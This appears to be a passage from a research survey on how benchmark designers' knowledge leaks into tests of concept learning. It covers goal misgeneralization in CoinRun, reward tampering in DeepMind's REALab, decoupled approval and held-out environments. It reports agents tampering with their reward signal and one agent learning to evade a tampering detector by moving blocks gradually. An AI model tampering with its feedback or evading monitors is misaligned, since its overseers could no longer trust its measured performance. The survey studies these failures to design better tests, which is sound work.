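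IRM's results also depend on how people construct the coloured pictures. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes a kind of swap test, in which colour has the stable relation to the label and shape does not. IRMv1's failures were more visible in this version. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) ran IRM's published code on a different coloured MNIST, with two colours for each label. IRM did no better than ordinary training under either of two ways of dividing the pictures into environments, though a network given only grey pictures worked perfectly. This shows that success on one set of coloured digits need not carry over to another, but it doesn't show that the settings caused the failure, because the datasets differ in several ways.

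### When validation data is fair

Tuning on data that resembles the test is defensible, because people who deploy a real system usually try it out first and can correct its settings if it does badly. A benchmark that forbids such tuning may be harder than real use.

Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from five hospitals, allows a test of this defence. The task is to decide whether the centre of each image shows a tumour. Three hospitals supply the training data and a fourth supplies the test data. Researchers can choose their settings on either 33,560 images held back from the training hospitals or 34,904 images from the fifth hospital, and Zhang and colleagues tried both. The makers of a real diagnostic system could also use either option.

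| Method | Settings chosen on training hospitals | Settings chosen on the fifth hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 66.6% | 70.2% |
| IRM after ordinary pretraining | 68.6% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary training on frozen Bonsai features | 78.2% | 78.6% |
| IRM on frozen Bonsai features | 78.0% | 79.1% |

Using the fifth hospital raised scores by at most 3.6 points. Without Bonsai, scores varied by six points or more between repeats, so even that gain may be due to chance. On ColoredMNIST, the test labels raised IRM's score by 55 points. IRM also showed no clear advantage over ordinary training on Camelyon17. The defence therefore justifies using a fifth hospital, but not the oracle scores on ColoredMNIST, which relied on labels from the test environment.

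A fairer version of ColoredMNIST might include a tuning environment where colour matches half the labels. Models that rely on colour would score 50% there and models that rely on shape 75%, so the better models would be easy to identify. But someone would have to know to vary colour. Using a fifth hospital doesn't require that kind of knowledge, because its equipment and procedures differ from the others' even if nobody has identified the differences.

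Very few labels can be enough to distinguish a model that classifies by shape from one that classifies by colour, if the labels come from the environment with reversed colours. On five labelled pictures drawn at random from that environment, the shape model gets more right than the colour model about 98% of the time. Using these labels for tuning is fair if users could obtain them, but then every method in the comparison should get them too, and should be free to train on them.

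The builders of a strawberry benchmark would need labels for rooms where the fruit and the button don't match. User2's button can't provide those labels, so someone has to look at the pedestal. If the teachers of a real system could make five such inspections, the builders may too, as long as they claim only that the method finds the concept with the help of five inspections. Inspections won't help against a rival that also fools the inspector, such as a very good plastic strawberry.

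The same difficulty arises in detecting measurement tampering. The trusted data in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* contains no tampering, so a monitor that has learned to recognise good outcomes and one that has learned to recognise good measurements will do equally well on it. Labels marking the fake successes in the untrusted data would distinguish the two monitors, but users of a real monitor wouldn't have those labels. Anyone who reports a score on this benchmark should therefore state which labels they used to choose hyperparameters.

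*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* encourages researchers who study how models generalise to try their techniques on its tasks, and predicts that this will require less knowledge of tampering than building benchmarks does. This division of work could reduce leakage, as long as the people developing the techniques don't see the real outcomes while tuning.

### One setting for every environment

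In reinforcement learning, researchers often tune an agent's hyperparameters separately for each environment and then report its best results. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) proposes using one setting for all environments. The researchers run every setting a few times in every environment. They then convert each score into the percentage of recorded scores in that environment that it beats, so that an easy environment doesn't count for more than a hard one. Finally, they select the setting with the highest average and run it many more times to estimate its performance reliably.

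One experiment compared four algorithms in six small environments. DeepQ, a neural-network agent, looked reliable when its hyperparameters were tuned for each environment. With the same hyperparameters in all six, it did worse than random behaviour in two. Tuning for each environment didn't change the ranking of the algorithms in this experiment, but it hid DeepQ's failure.

Requiring one setting for all environments limits how much information the designers can pass on. Someone who picks from 20 settings separately for each of six environments can pass on up to 26 bits, compared with at most 4.3 bits for a single choice used in all six. The requirement would also have ruled out the special exploration rate that Leike and colleagues used in their whisky grid.

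Luck can also mislead people who select the best of many runs. On the Cartpole task, about 70% of the runs of one standard agent scored around 20 points and the other 30% scored around 250, so three runs at the same setting will all score around 20 about a third of the time. To measure how often luck leads to wrong conclusions, Patterson and colleagues ran each algorithm 250 times at every setting, which gave them a nearly certain ranking. They then simulated 10,000 papers that used fewer runs. With three runs per setting, between 7% and 54% of the simulated papers ranked the algorithms wrongly, depending on the environment. With 30 runs, up to 22% did, and with 100 runs, at most 1% did.

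The rule for selecting hyperparameters matters even with plenty of runs. For the same agent on Cartpole, one step size (how much the agent changes with each update) gave the best runs, another gave the best average, and a third best avoided very bad runs. A team that cares about safety would probably want the third, but most papers report the best average.

Using one hyperparameter setting in every environment doesn't remove leakage from a value-learning test. Patterson and colleagues choose the setting and report the results on the same environments, so the final runs correct for luck but not for a setting that happens to suit those environments. If the fruit were the intended concept in all six rooms of a strawberry benchmark, builders could still look for a setting that produces fruit-seekers. This wouldn't help them if the button were the intended concept in half of the rooms and the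 learner had no information about which rooms those were.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* goes further and advises against reporting results from the best settings found in an environment. It recommends planning how to choose settings before an experiment, showing how performance changes over a wide range of them, and widening the range if the best value lies at its edge. It also warns that default settings can be unfair to baseline methods. In a strawberry benchmark, the builders could follow this advice by reporting how many of their 20 settings produced a fruit-seeker. Readers would draw very different conclusions if 18 settings did so than if only one did, even if the best version scored the same in both cases.

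### How common selective reporting is

Audits collected by Kapoor and Narayanan found problems in 53 of 100 papers in neuropsychiatry, 48 of 71 in clinical epidemiology, all 62 papers in one radiology review, and 11 of 58 in one software engineering review. These figures don't give a rate for machine learning as a whole, because people are more likely to audit a field when they suspect something is wrong.

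Audits of published work do not measure designer knowledge leakage directly, and they are likely to miss much of the leakage that occurs through tuning. An auditor can find duplicate cases in two data files, or a feature that gives away the label, but a researcher who changes a hyperparameter such as λ after seeing the final score may leave no trace, particularly if the paper lists only the final settings.

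Selective reporting also happens outside research papers. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by people's votes, some companies could test several versions of a model in private and publish only the one with the best score, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Only a handful of companies knew they could do this. In a simulation, testing 20 private versions raised the best score by about 50 points compared with no private testing. On the usual Elo scale, 50 points raises a model's expected share of votes against an equal opponent from 50% to about 57%.

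The 50-point figure comes from a simulation, so it illustrates what the practice can do and isn't an estimate of any company's advantage. Leaderboard voters also don't have a single intended concept in mind. But the same selection rule rewards a lucky fruit-seeker, and readers who see only the published version can't tell how many others there were.

### When an AI system does the tuning

AI agents can now run this kind of search, making many more attempts than a person would. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception and flattery. The agents proposed training methods and data, and tried to improve several safety benchmarks at once without making the model less capable.

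The agents could overfit, since they are working towards scores they can see. Chen and colleagues therefore also tested the best methods on a held-out benchmark, in simulated conversations over several turns, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had worked on. The improvements carried over in all three tests. A method that only exploited quirks of the original benchmarks would probably have failed at least one of them, so these results are much better evidence than the original scores alone.

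The strength of this evidence depends on when the researchers picked the "best" method. Anthropic's summary of the study describes the additional benchmarks as withheld, but keeping them from the agents isn't enough. If the researchers compared several methods on a withheld benchmark and then presented the winner, that benchmark became part of the tuning. To avoid this, they would have to choose the method before running the additional benchmarks.

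Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and perfect performance on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. The agents tested their ideas repeatedly, so the comparison is fair only if the human researchers could test and revise theirs as often. Hints from people don't seem to explain the agents' success, because Chen and colleagues found that starting the agents with human ideas didn't improve their results.

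All of these checks concern failures that people had already named and could measure. Telling an agent to reduce deception identifies the wrong behaviour for it, much as teachers would by telling a learner to ignore the button. The study supports using automated search on known problems, but it doesn't test whether the agents could find a rival concept that nobody had pointed out to them.

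## Experiments on leakage through the design of the environment

Even if a team gives its learner a complete feature list and never changes a setting after seeing a score, the team can make the learner pass by changing the world it trains in. For example, the team can make strawberries the only red objects in the room.

Designers could also make the rival behavior hard to discover by placing the button far from where the learner starts. A learner that never presses the button can't learn that pressing it earns a "yes". Suppose the learner starts by moving at random in four directions, and only one route leads to the button. It will reach a button four steps away about once in 256 attempts, and one eight steps away about once in 65,536. In 10,000 attempts, it would press the nearer button about 39 times but have only a 14% chance of pressing the farther one at all.

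Experiments with trained networks and agents show that choices like these can decide the result.

### The cue a network picks by default

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, built training sets in which several cues predict the label equally well, and recorded which cue neural networks adopted. With two cues, for example, the first class might contain only red squares, the second only green ellipses and the third only blue triangles. A network can classify every training picture correctly by colour or shape alone. The test includes every combination of colour and shape, such as green squares, so the network's answers show which cue it uses.

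Scimeca and colleagues scored each network once for every cue. A network that relies entirely on colour scores 100% when colour is the right answer and 33.3% when shape is, because colour and shape agree in a third of the combinations.

One study trained three quite different kinds of network on images of simple shapes on a black background, with four cues available: colour, size, shape and orientation. Each kind was trained ten times from different random starts. All three strongly preferred colour. Two of them scored near 100% on colour and stayed at 33.3% on the other cues. The third, a standard image network called ResNet20, also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. When colour was removed as a cue, the networks preferred size.

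This order matches how hard each cue is to learn. Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest version of ResNet20 that could learn each cue almost perfectly. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. They argue that a network can encode a simple rule in far more ways than a complicated one, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule. As evidence, they randomly shifted the parameters of networks that had learned the other cues, then retrained them. The larger the shift, the more the retrained networks relied on colour.

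The preference was weaker on photographs of faces, where networks favoured ethnicity over gender and gender over age. None of these cues fully explained their success on pictures like those in training, so the networks were probably also using something the researchers hadn't labelled. Designers who know of two concepts in their toy benchmark may also have missed a third.

An ordinary network with no method for identifying concepts will pass a benchmark if the builders declare colour to be the intended concept, but fail if they declare shape, even though the training pictures and labels are identical. A pass may therefore show only that the intended concept is the one the network learns by default. ColoredMNIST avoids this problem because its intended concept is shape. Builders of other benchmarks can check for the problem by reporting how an ordinary network scores. If the ordinary network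 also passes, the benchmark provides no evidence for the new method.

Agents that learn from reward also have defaults. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the line to get there. Langosco and colleagues call this a failure if the agent is meant to collect lines, but the same result would be a success if it were meant to collect yellow things.

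### A coin at the end of every level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game for measuring how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. The agent starts at the far left and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right, which provides the only reward. The level also ends when the agent touches the coin, so the timing of the ending can also reveal the goal.

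CoinRun served its designers' purpose by showing that agents could overfit even with 16,000 training levels. But no number of new levels can distinguish an agent that seeks coins from one that just runs right. The paper that introduced CoinRun also includes a variant with coins scattered over many platforms, where the agent sometimes has to retrace its steps, so always running right would not be enough.

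Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

The researchers then trained more agents, varying the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. When just 2% of levels had one, agents skipped the coin and ran to the end much less often, and larger shares reduced this further. An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so the researchers also measured how often it would hit an invisible one. Even agents that had never seen a randomly placed coin in training missed the visible coin slightly less often than the invisible one, so the coin may have had some influence on them.

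*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the last 20% of each training level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. In a maze, however, an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept using the location as a guide until they spread the cheese over quite a large area.

Training with the coin at the end of every level produces a very different agent from training with it there in 98% of levels. The other 2% is about 2,000 levels, and to create them someone has to know that the coin's position needs to vary. As with cropping the HappyFaces pictures, using that knowledge is leakage if the builders claim that their method handles rivals nobody has foreseen.

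Even the people running the experiment may misidentify the rival goal. Langosco and colleagues' agent had an *actor*, which chose its moves, and a *critic*, which predicted future reward. The critic's predictions were highest near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible, which suggests that the rival goal was "reach the wall". But when the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept moving right all 114 times it got there. A builder who removed the wall to eliminate the rival goal would have left "move right" in place.

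The choice of test levels can also hide a rival goal. In another of their games, an agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. A test with the original proportions would not have revealed the problem.

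### Searching for the revealing levels

Training could also search for such levels automatically. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studied this in small grid mazes where the cheese is usually in a corner. *Regret* is the gap between the reward an agent gets in a level and the most it could have got.

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. An agent that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so ordinary training may never correct it. Minimax regret training adds an adversary that searches for levels where the agent's regret is largest. This agent's regret can be as high as 1 when the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary keeps presenting those levels until the agent changes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the agent can see the whole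 level and training brings its worst-case regret close enough to the minimum, the agent will do nearly as well as possible on any mixture of the available levels.

In their experiments, agents trained with existing methods of this kind went to the corner less often than agents trained ordinarily on random levels, but some still went there. The experiments didn't use CoinRun levels, so they don't establish that the method would find the moved coin.

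The method reduces one kind of leakage, because the designers don't need to know the rival or choose the levels that expose it. But they still need a generator that can produce those levels and a reward that is correct in them. The strawberry toy lacks such a reward. If the label button supplies the reward, an agent that presses it has zero regret, so the adversary finds no fault.

### What Aligned AI gave its method

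In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues claimed to have solved the moved-coin test with ACE, Aligned AI's proprietary algorithm. (Daniels and colleagues later used the same name for their method with two heads.) The agent went through five steps.

1. It trained on levels with the coin at the end, and recorded which situations brought a reward.
2. It explored 50 levels with moved coins, going mainly right, and saved pictures from the first 50 steps. It received no rewards there.
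3. ACE compared these pictures with the earlier ones and produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin.
4. A person looked at a typical picture for each candidate and chose the coin.
5. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using its own version of the chosen goal as the reward.

The researchers also tested a "prudent" agent, which skipped the person's choice and pursued the average of the two goals. Their baseline was a simple program that kept moving or jumping right.

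| Agent | Share of 50,000 levels in which it got the coin |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% |
| ACE with the person's choice | 71.70% |

ACE beat the baseline by more than four times as much as ordinary training did. Armstrong and colleagues also show ACE turning back for a coin in a level where the ordinary agent kept jumping against the end wall. ACE clearly identified the coin as a possible goal, but the ordinary agent shows no sign of this.

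ACE had more help than the original test allows, though. Langosco and colleagues kept the levels with moved coins out of training in their main test, whereas ACE saw 50 of them before choosing its goal and trained on more afterwards. An agent can learn from those levels that the coin isn't always at the end, which it can't learn from the original training levels. Using them is reasonable if a real system can observe a new environment before it has to act. The method also produced exactly two candidate goals in a game where the researchers were already considering two.

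The person's choice is also fair, like the labels that pick a head in DivDis, but once ACE has found both goals, that choice alone settles which one is right. Prudent ACE's 65.42% is almost exactly halfway between the scores of ordinary training and full ACE. Choosing the goal by coin toss would give about the same average, assuming an agent told to reach the right-hand end does as well as the ordinarily trained one.

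Fortune (2023) described the system as testing for itself which objective best fit the new data. In the paper, a person chooses the objective, and a footnote leaves automatic selection to later work. According to Fortune, Armstrong saw good progress with half as many examples, and the company hoped to eventually need no examples.

The 71.70% figure is also hard to judge because the paper doesn't include an agent trained on moved coins with the true reward, which would show how many of the missed coins were too hard to reach. Outsiders couldn't check how Aligned AI had chosen its settings because the algorithm was proprietary. The result is promising, but it comes from one game and falls well short of supporting the paper's claim that the problem is solvable in general.

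### Putting the labels inside the world

Yudkowsky specified a learner that can operate the label button itself. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-dimensional simulator, built at DeepMind, that comes close to this. An agent moves around collecting apples and gets all its feedback through objects in the room, such as a pair of blocks whose distance apart represents a number. A program standing in for the human supervisor moves one block to set the number, and the agent learns from whatever number the blocks show.

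The agent can pick up either block. Moving the block that the supervisor's program sets spoils the current reading, while moving the block from which distance is measured spoils every later reading as well. A hidden true reward records how well the agent does the intended task.

Kumar and colleagues let designers put any knowledge they like into the supervisor's program, even the best strategy, but not into the agent. They reason that people know their own preferences, while an agent has to learn about them through a channel it can disturb. They also suggest a stricter rule that leaves less to judgement, under which the designers would know only a class of tasks and the agent would find out which task it faced from the feedback alone. A preference for apples built into the agent would then fail whenever the task was something else.

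In the strawberry toy, the position of the blocks mattered as much as the position of the button. Agents could collect the apples without encountering the blocks, and when the blocks were too far from the apples, agents didn't explore enough to discover tampering. Kumar and colleagues therefore adjusted the distance to make tampering happen, but a team that wanted its agent to look safe could adjust it to prevent tampering. A report of a safe agent should include results at several distances and show that an ordinary agent does tamper in the same room.

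*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) compares an ordinary agent with one that received its rewards through a secure channel. The ordinary agent tampered in 78% of episodes and earned an average true reward of 1.0. The agent with the secure channel earned an average of 14.8 and disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, presumably by accident.

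### How decoupled approval works

In ordinary training, an agent takes an action and then learns from the feedback on that action. If the action is "move the block", it corrupts the feedback before the agent reads it. With decoupled approval, the agent instead draws two actions independently from its current strategy at each step. It carries out one, asks the supervisor how good the other would be, and learns only from that answer.

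Suppose the supervisor scores "fetch an apple" as 1 and "move the block" as 0, but moving the block adds 10 to the score the blocks show. In ordinary training, the agent sees a score of 1 for fetching and 10 for moving the block, so it learns to move the block. Suppose instead that a decoupled agent moves the block half the time. This tampering adds 5 on average to the score it sees for whichever action it asks about. Fetching averages 6 and moving the block averages 5, so fetching still leads by the correct margin of 1.

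Uesato and colleagues prove this for what they call *additive, query-independent corruption*. If *k* is the action the agent asks about and *s′* is the situation its actual move leads to, the reading is

reading = approval(*k*) + corruption(*s′*).

Because the agent draws the two actions independently, the corruption term has no effect on the average direction of learning.

In one version of their experiment, agents that learned from approval without decoupling tampered in 18% of episodes, and decoupling reduced this to 6%, the same rate as the secure agent. With a different learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. The designers did not program the supervisor to penalize tampering, so their knowledge of what tampering looks like doesn't explain these reductions.

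A method that did use designer knowledge failed to prevent tampering. It trained a network to detect tampering and penalised the agent whenever the network raised an alarm. The network caught another agent's tampering in 98% of episodes, but the agent trained against it learned to move both blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The guarantee depends on the designer's assumption that tampering shifts the answers to all questions equally. A strawberry learner could break this assumption by persuading User2 that plastic strawberries are real. She would then approve of plastic strawberries in particular, and the extra approval would no longer cancel out. A yes-or-no button also breaks the assumption, though less badly. If the learner holds the button down for a fraction *p* of its moves, questions about fetching fruit always get a "yes", while questions about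 pressing the button get a "yes" a fraction *p* of the time. The difference in favor of fruit is 1 − *p*, so the correct signal weakens as the learner presses more often.

Decoupled approval also needs a supervisor who judges every proposed action accurately, including its later consequences. In these experiments, the approval came from a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards. Uesato and colleagues say that people would provide the approval in real tasks, and leave open how to make it accurate. Their result is good evidence that decoupling protects a correct signal from a learner that can disturb it. It isn't evidence about mistakes like User2's slips on banana peel, because this supervisor doesn't make them.

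### Exchanging the right and wrong answers

A swap test repeats a benchmark with the intended and rival concepts exchanged, keeping the learner's features and settings the same. Suppose every training picture is either a red square labelled "yes" or a blue circle labelled "no". The teachers mean colour in one version and shape in the other. The test pictures are red circles and blue squares.

With only those training pictures, the two versions look identical to the learner. It can't reliably pass both, for the same reason that no learner can beat the coin toss in the uninformative control. This kind of swap would fail good methods along with bad ones, so each version needs some legitimate evidence for its own answer, which real teachers could also supply. For example, the teachers could add a few red circles, labelled "yes" if they mean colour and "no" if they mean shape.

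| Learner | Teachers mean colour | Teachers mean shape |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always uses colour | passes | fails |
| Always uses shape | fails | passes |
| Uses the added labels | passes | passes |

The result also depends on how many labels testers add. Suppose a learner starts out favouring colour by 10 bits and treats each added label as 90% reliable, which makes each label worth log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. The learner passes the colour version with no added labels, but needs four to pass the shape version. Testers who add only three would wrongly conclude that it ignores evidence, when it has a strong default that one more label would overcome. They should try several amounts and report how many labels the learner needs in each direction. Langosco and colleagues' 2% of levels is a rough measurement of this kind, for a default that favours position over coins.

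In the strawberry toy, User2's labels already favour the button, so swapping the goals makes the test easier unless the builders balance the two versions. They could give the learner the same number of inspections in both. The inspector would say "yes" to fruit on the pedestal in one version and to a pressed button in the other. A learner that passes both versions must be using the inspections.

Failing a swap doesn't always mean the answer leaked in. A rule that favours objects over buttons will fail when the button is the goal, but its designers may claim only that it identifies objects. A fairer swap for testing that claim would exchange strawberries and teapots.

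Builders can also keep the goal and swap only the colours of the fruit and the button, to check whether a pass depended on those colours. They have to keep the learner's settings the same in all these repeats, because a team that picks new settings for each version could pass them all by supplying the answer each time.

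## Tests on held-out environments

Designers who can tune their method to every version of a test can pass them all, so the evaluator has to withhold some versions. The designers build and tune the method on one set of environments, and the evaluator scores it on others.

### What a single environment can't control for

In 2011, Whiteson and colleagues worked out how to test reinforcement learning agents on held-out environments. They treat an evaluation as an interaction between a designer, who submits an agent, and an evaluator, who scores it. They assume that the designer cares only about the score. Real designers are seldom like that, but if even a selfish designer can't manipulate a test, honest designers don't have to worry about their own biases affecting the results.

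They object that tests on a single environment don't control for what the designer already knows about it. If next year's agent scores higher, the algorithm may be better, or the designer may just know the environment better. Single-environment results can still be informative if designers try in good faith to ignore what they know, but nobody can be sure they succeed.

They also argue that an agent has nothing to learn about if the target distribution contains only one environment. An agent uses data to find out which environment it is in, and if there is only one, the designer can work out the best strategy beforehand. Likewise, the builders of a strawberry benchmark don't need a learner if the fruit is always the right answer.

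### Three ways to hold environments back

The remedy is a *generalized environment*, which is a set of environments, each with a probability of being chosen. Each trial uses an environment newly drawn from the set. In Generalized Helicopter Hovering, a task from the Reinforcement Learning Competitions, the agent has to keep a helicopter close to a fixed point in wind whose velocity is unknown and differs between trials. The designer can't tune the agent in advance to the wind in a particular trial, so the agent has to adapt in flight.

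In the *open* method, designers know the generator that produces the environments and can draw as many as they like for tuning. The evaluator then draws new ones for the test, so designers gain nothing by specialising in a particular environment, though they may specialise in the generator. Whiteson and colleagues count this as fitting rather than overfitting, because the generator defines the range of situations the agent is meant to handle. It becomes a problem if the generator only approximates that range. For example, an evaluator who knows little about real winds has to guess what they are like, and designers can exploit the guess. They call this *uncertainty overfitting*.

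The *secret* method hides the generator. Designers get a fixed batch of environments for tuning, and the evaluator tests their agent on other environments drawn from the same generator. The method doesn't require a mathematical description of the generator, as long as someone can collect sample environments. But the designers can't run the test themselves, so they need a neutral third party, and the generator has to stay hidden for as long as people want to compare methods. Whiteson and colleagues think this is feasible for a competition but probably not for comparisons over several years.

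The *meta-generalized* method uses another layer of random sampling instead of secrecy. Designers know a distribution over generators. The evaluator draws one generator, runs a series of trials on environments from it, then draws another and repeats the process. One series might take place in a windy region and the next in a calm one, so an agent can learn about the region as well as the wind in the current environment.

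| Method | What designers know | What they can still exploit | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single environment | the test environment | everything about it | none |
| Open | the generator | differences between the generator and the target distribution | someone has to specify the generator |
| Secret | a fixed batch of samples | whatever the samples reveal | a trusted third party, and usually only one use |
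| Meta-generalized | a distribution over generators | errors in that distribution | a more elaborate specification and many more trials |

In their slides, Whiteson and colleagues say the last two methods give the same protection, so the choice between them depends on whether secrecy or computing time is easier to obtain. The meta-generalized method is more practical for a toy benchmark than it would be for helicopters, because a toy benchmark runs quickly.

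### An adaptive learner, a baseline and a cheater

To test the open method, Whiteson and colleagues compared three families of agents that use *tile coding*, which divides the range of each measurement, such as a car's position, into tiles and learns values for them. A simple version requires the range in advance. If the specified range is much too wide, most tiles cover values that never occur, and the agent can't make fine distinctions among those that do.

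The adaptive family started with no information about the range, and spread its tiles over a wider range whenever a value fell outside the current one. The baseline family used one fixed range, wide enough for every environment in the experiment. The third family, which Whiteson and colleagues call the cheater, received the exact range for each environment.

The environments were variations on three standard tasks: Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill; Acrobot, where a jointed arm has to swing itself upwards; and Puddle World, where the agent has to cross a surface and should avoid the puddles. Whiteson and colleagues added random disturbances of varying strength to the effects of actions. They also stretched, shifted, inverted or otherwise distorted the agent's readings, and made some starting positions fixed and others random.

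Each family had 3,024 configurations, which combined seven learning rates, nine settings for how far back credit for a reward extends, four numbers of tile layers, four tile sizes and three layouts. Every configuration ran once, for 70,000 steps, in each of 25 tuning environments. The configuration with the best average reward then ran once in each of 100 new test environments. Whiteson and colleagues did this separately for each of the three exercises.

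The adaptive agents did significantly better than the baseline in all three environments and roughly matched the cheater. A test on one environment could not have shown this advantage, because the designer of the baseline would have found the right range by trial and error and typed it in.

Whiteson and colleagues admit that the setup was artificial and that they designed the distribution of environments to favour the adaptive approach. The result is therefore weak evidence of how useful range adaptation is in practice. It does show that testing on varied environments can detect a kind of learning that designer knowledge would otherwise make unnecessary.

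A cheater would be worth including in a concept-identification test too. It would be a learner told the intended concept in every room, and the baseline would always pursue the same concept. The difference between their scores measures how much knowing the intended concept improves the score. If there is no difference, the test can't distinguish a method that finds the intended concept from one whose designers supplied it.

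Average scores can mislead when environments score on different scales. When Whiteson and colleagues pooled the three exercises, the adaptive agent with the best average score did significantly worse in head-to-head comparisons than the one they had chosen by counting head-to-head wins. Large penalties in one exercise can outweigh all the results from another.

### What has to vary between the rooms

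Held-out rooms only remove the designer's knowledge of things that vary from room to room, so the goal has to vary too. Each room then needs some legitimate evidence of its goal, as in a swap test. If fruit is the goal in 80 rooms and the button in 20, a learner that always goes for the fruit still scores 80%, so an even split is better.

The secret method can test learners on rare variations that the builders didn't anticipate. Suppose 2% of rooms contain a convincing plastic strawberry. A batch of 25 tuning rooms has a 60% chance of containing none, in which case the builders may never think of the possibility. A batch of 100 test rooms has an 87% chance of containing at least one. But a learner that mistakes every plastic strawberry for a real one loses only about two points on average, so the evaluator should report results for each kind of room as well as the overall score.

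### Tasks that are new to the developer

Chollet argues that a test of broad ability should use tasks unknown to both the system and its developers, which requires more than new draws from a generator. He notes that developer-aware generalisation is the same as system-centric generalisation if one counts the developer as part of the system, in which case the system has in effect seen whatever the developer has seen.

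Adding more tasks to a benchmark doesn't meet this requirement if developers know the list, because they can practise on each task and build knowledge of it into their systems. Chollet thinks unseen levels of CoinRun don't meet it either, because they come from a known distribution. He calls the ability to handle them *local generalisation*. Intelligence tests for people depend on nobody practising for them, which is much harder to enforce when engineers prepare the test-taker.

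The open method fails Chollet's requirement because designers know the generator. But Chollet doesn't really disagree with Whiteson and colleagues, because their tests support different claims. The open method is enough for a team that says its method works in strawberry rooms of a published kind. A team that says its method will find rivals nobody has foreseen, as Aligned AI does for HappyFaces, needs tasks of a kind its designers haven't seen. It is hard to keep supplying such tasks, because a task is no longer new to developers once they have seen it.

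### What hidden-task competitions found

Several competitions have used versions of this idea. The Reinforcement Learning Competitions varied the conditions of known tasks, as in the helicopter example. Chollet mentions two that went further, the General Video Game AI competition and the Animal-AI Olympics, which evaluated agents on games or tasks that the entrants hadn't seen.

Such contests on his own benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), are well documented. Each puzzle in the original version, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. Entrants can study public puzzles, but the competition scores them on private ones.

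The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the contests. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that 913 teams entered in 2020. The winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-crafted operations. Because the puzzles were private, the program's makers couldn't code the answers to individual ones, but they could still use their knowledge of this type of puzzle to choose suitable operations.

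In 2024, the best score on the private puzzles was 53.5%, achieved by further training a system on each new puzzle's examples. In 2025, the contest moved to a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, and the winner scored 24%, partly by training on artificially generated puzzles. In 2026, the winner scored 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The winning team's press release, published by FinanzNachrichten as *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, gives the same figure.

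These gains are real in the sense that the entrants hadn't seen the private puzzles, but they don't show how much came from better general methods and how much from people learning what ARC puzzles are like. An evaluator could separate the two by testing the winning systems, unchanged, on hidden tasks of another type.

### One model, two harnesses

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaced puzzles with small turn-based games. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has a few possible actions and gets no instructions, so it has to work out what counts as winning. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players. This resembles the strawberry problem more closely than the old puzzles did, but finishing a level confirms that the agent found the goal, which User2's button does not do.

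There are 25 public games and 110 private ones. The Foundation doesn't report scores on the public games. To show why, it released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying moves that people made, which is the same trick as in the Mountain Car example.

*ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes this *task-specific* overfitting from *domain-specific* overfitting, preparing a system for this type of game in general. Developers can do that by training a model on thousands of similar games, or by writing suitable strategies into its *harness*, the software that passes the model observations, stores its history and carries out its moves.

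To see how much a harness could contribute, the Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set, most of which the researchers hadn't seen. On a variant of one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke. On another game it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The Foundation concludes that performance with such harnesses doesn't carry over to unseen games. Its own example only partly supports this, because the game with the 97.1% score isn't among the three it lists as targets. The harness seems to have carried over to some new games and not to others.

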